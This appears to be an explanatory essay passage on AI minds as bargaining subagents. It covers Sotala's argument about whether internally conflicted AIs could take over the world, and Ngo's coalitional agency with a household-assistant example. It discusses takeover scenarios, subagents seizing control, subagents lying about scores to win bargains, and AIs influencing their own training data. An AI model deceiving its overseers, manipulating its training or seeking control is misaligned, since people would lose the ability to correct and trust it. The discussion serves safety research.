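Some people argue that any sufficiently complex AI will have too much internal conflict to pursue a single goal, so we should worry less about one AI taking over the world. Kaj Sotala, who writes about minds as collections of subagents, accepts part of this. He expects capable minds to keep specialised subsystems because forcing all their information through one central point is inefficient. How much priority each subsystem should get depends on the environment, so he thinks developers will have to work much of this out by trial and error.

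His example is an AI whose priorities give control to a subsystem that thinks about nanotechnology. That subsystem keeps working on minute theoretical details long after they have stopped being useful. Other subsystems may recognise this but cannot change the priorities. If they could, each would have a reason to seize control and keep it. The household assistant's parts would have the same incentive if they could edit the weights in the arbitration rule.

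Sotala therefore thinks it likely that the first superintelligent AI would fail at something as complex as taking over the world. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because people and organisations also have internal conflicts and still largely act as if they had unified goals. AI systems could become much more unified than people, and many developers will keep trying. If each attempt had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of producing a sufficiently unified system, twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

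His account predicts that early systems will often fail by giving one subsystem too much control for too long, and that later systems will do so less often. Researchers could check this by giving successive systems long projects and measuring how long each one continues with work that no longer helps. A commenter objected that an AI needn't be a perfect maximiser to be dangerous, because it only has to pursue a bad goal well enough that people can't stop it. Sotala agreed that internal conflict doesn't remove the risk. He thought the original argument was aimed mainly at scenarios in which one extremely capable AI suddenly takes over.

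### Goals that bargain

In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, asks what would happen if an agent's goals bargained with one another. He treats the goals as subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. They also bargain with the agent's wish to make its goals more systematic. Outside incentives affect the strength of each side's position but don't settle the outcome.

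On this account, a simple goal can keep its influence after more sophisticated ones develop, because of an earlier agreement. Ngo says, for example, that his childhood goals still affect what he does. This prediction differs from the view that smarter AIs will simplify their goals until they maximise one thing.

Ngo acknowledges that all of this is speculative. Subagents may not understand their situation, and training changes a network whether or not its goals agree. Nothing outside the agent enforces the bargains. Ngo suggests that AIs may eventually influence their own training, for example by choosing the data. He also suggests that an agent might keep its past promises so that it can expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now.

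He suggests that a subagent with human-friendly goals might gain influence because it could warn people about the other subagents, even if it never did. An experimenter could test this on the household assistant by closing the guardian's channel to the family while keeping its scores and the arbitration rule the same. If the planner then began proposing riskier trips, that would show that part of the guardian's influence had come from its ability to warn the family.

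Ngo has also begun to look for rules that give subagents no reason to lie. Adding scores does give them a reason. On the original scale, the planner could report 20 for the mountains instead of 6, raising the total from −2 to 12, above the lake's 3. He conjectures that subagents bargaining over how to decide would often settle on something like a prediction market for beliefs, auctions for plans and votes for values. If someone proved this, a developer could treat the market's prices as the system's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals.

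A critic replied that two merging AIs should want a deal that neither could improve for itself without hurting the other, and that such deals generally produce an expected-utility maximiser. Another commenter defended adding up the parties' utilities with negotiated weights. Ngo replied that this approach fails when the parties can lie while bargaining or abandon the deal later.

He offers the rule "I cut, you choose" as a simple alternative for dividing a cake. In the household assistant, the planner could name two of the three trips and let the guardian pick one. The planner should name the mountains and the lake, because the guardian will then pick the lake. If the guardian does the naming, it should offer the lake and staying at home, and the planner will also pick the lake. Neither reports a score, so exaggeration and the tenfold change of scale have no effect. But the rule can fail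 if the list gets longer. Suppose it also includes a remote mountain hut, which the planner scores at 5 and the guardian at −10. The planner can now offer the hut and the mountain hotel, and the guardian, choosing honestly, will send the grandfather to the hotel.
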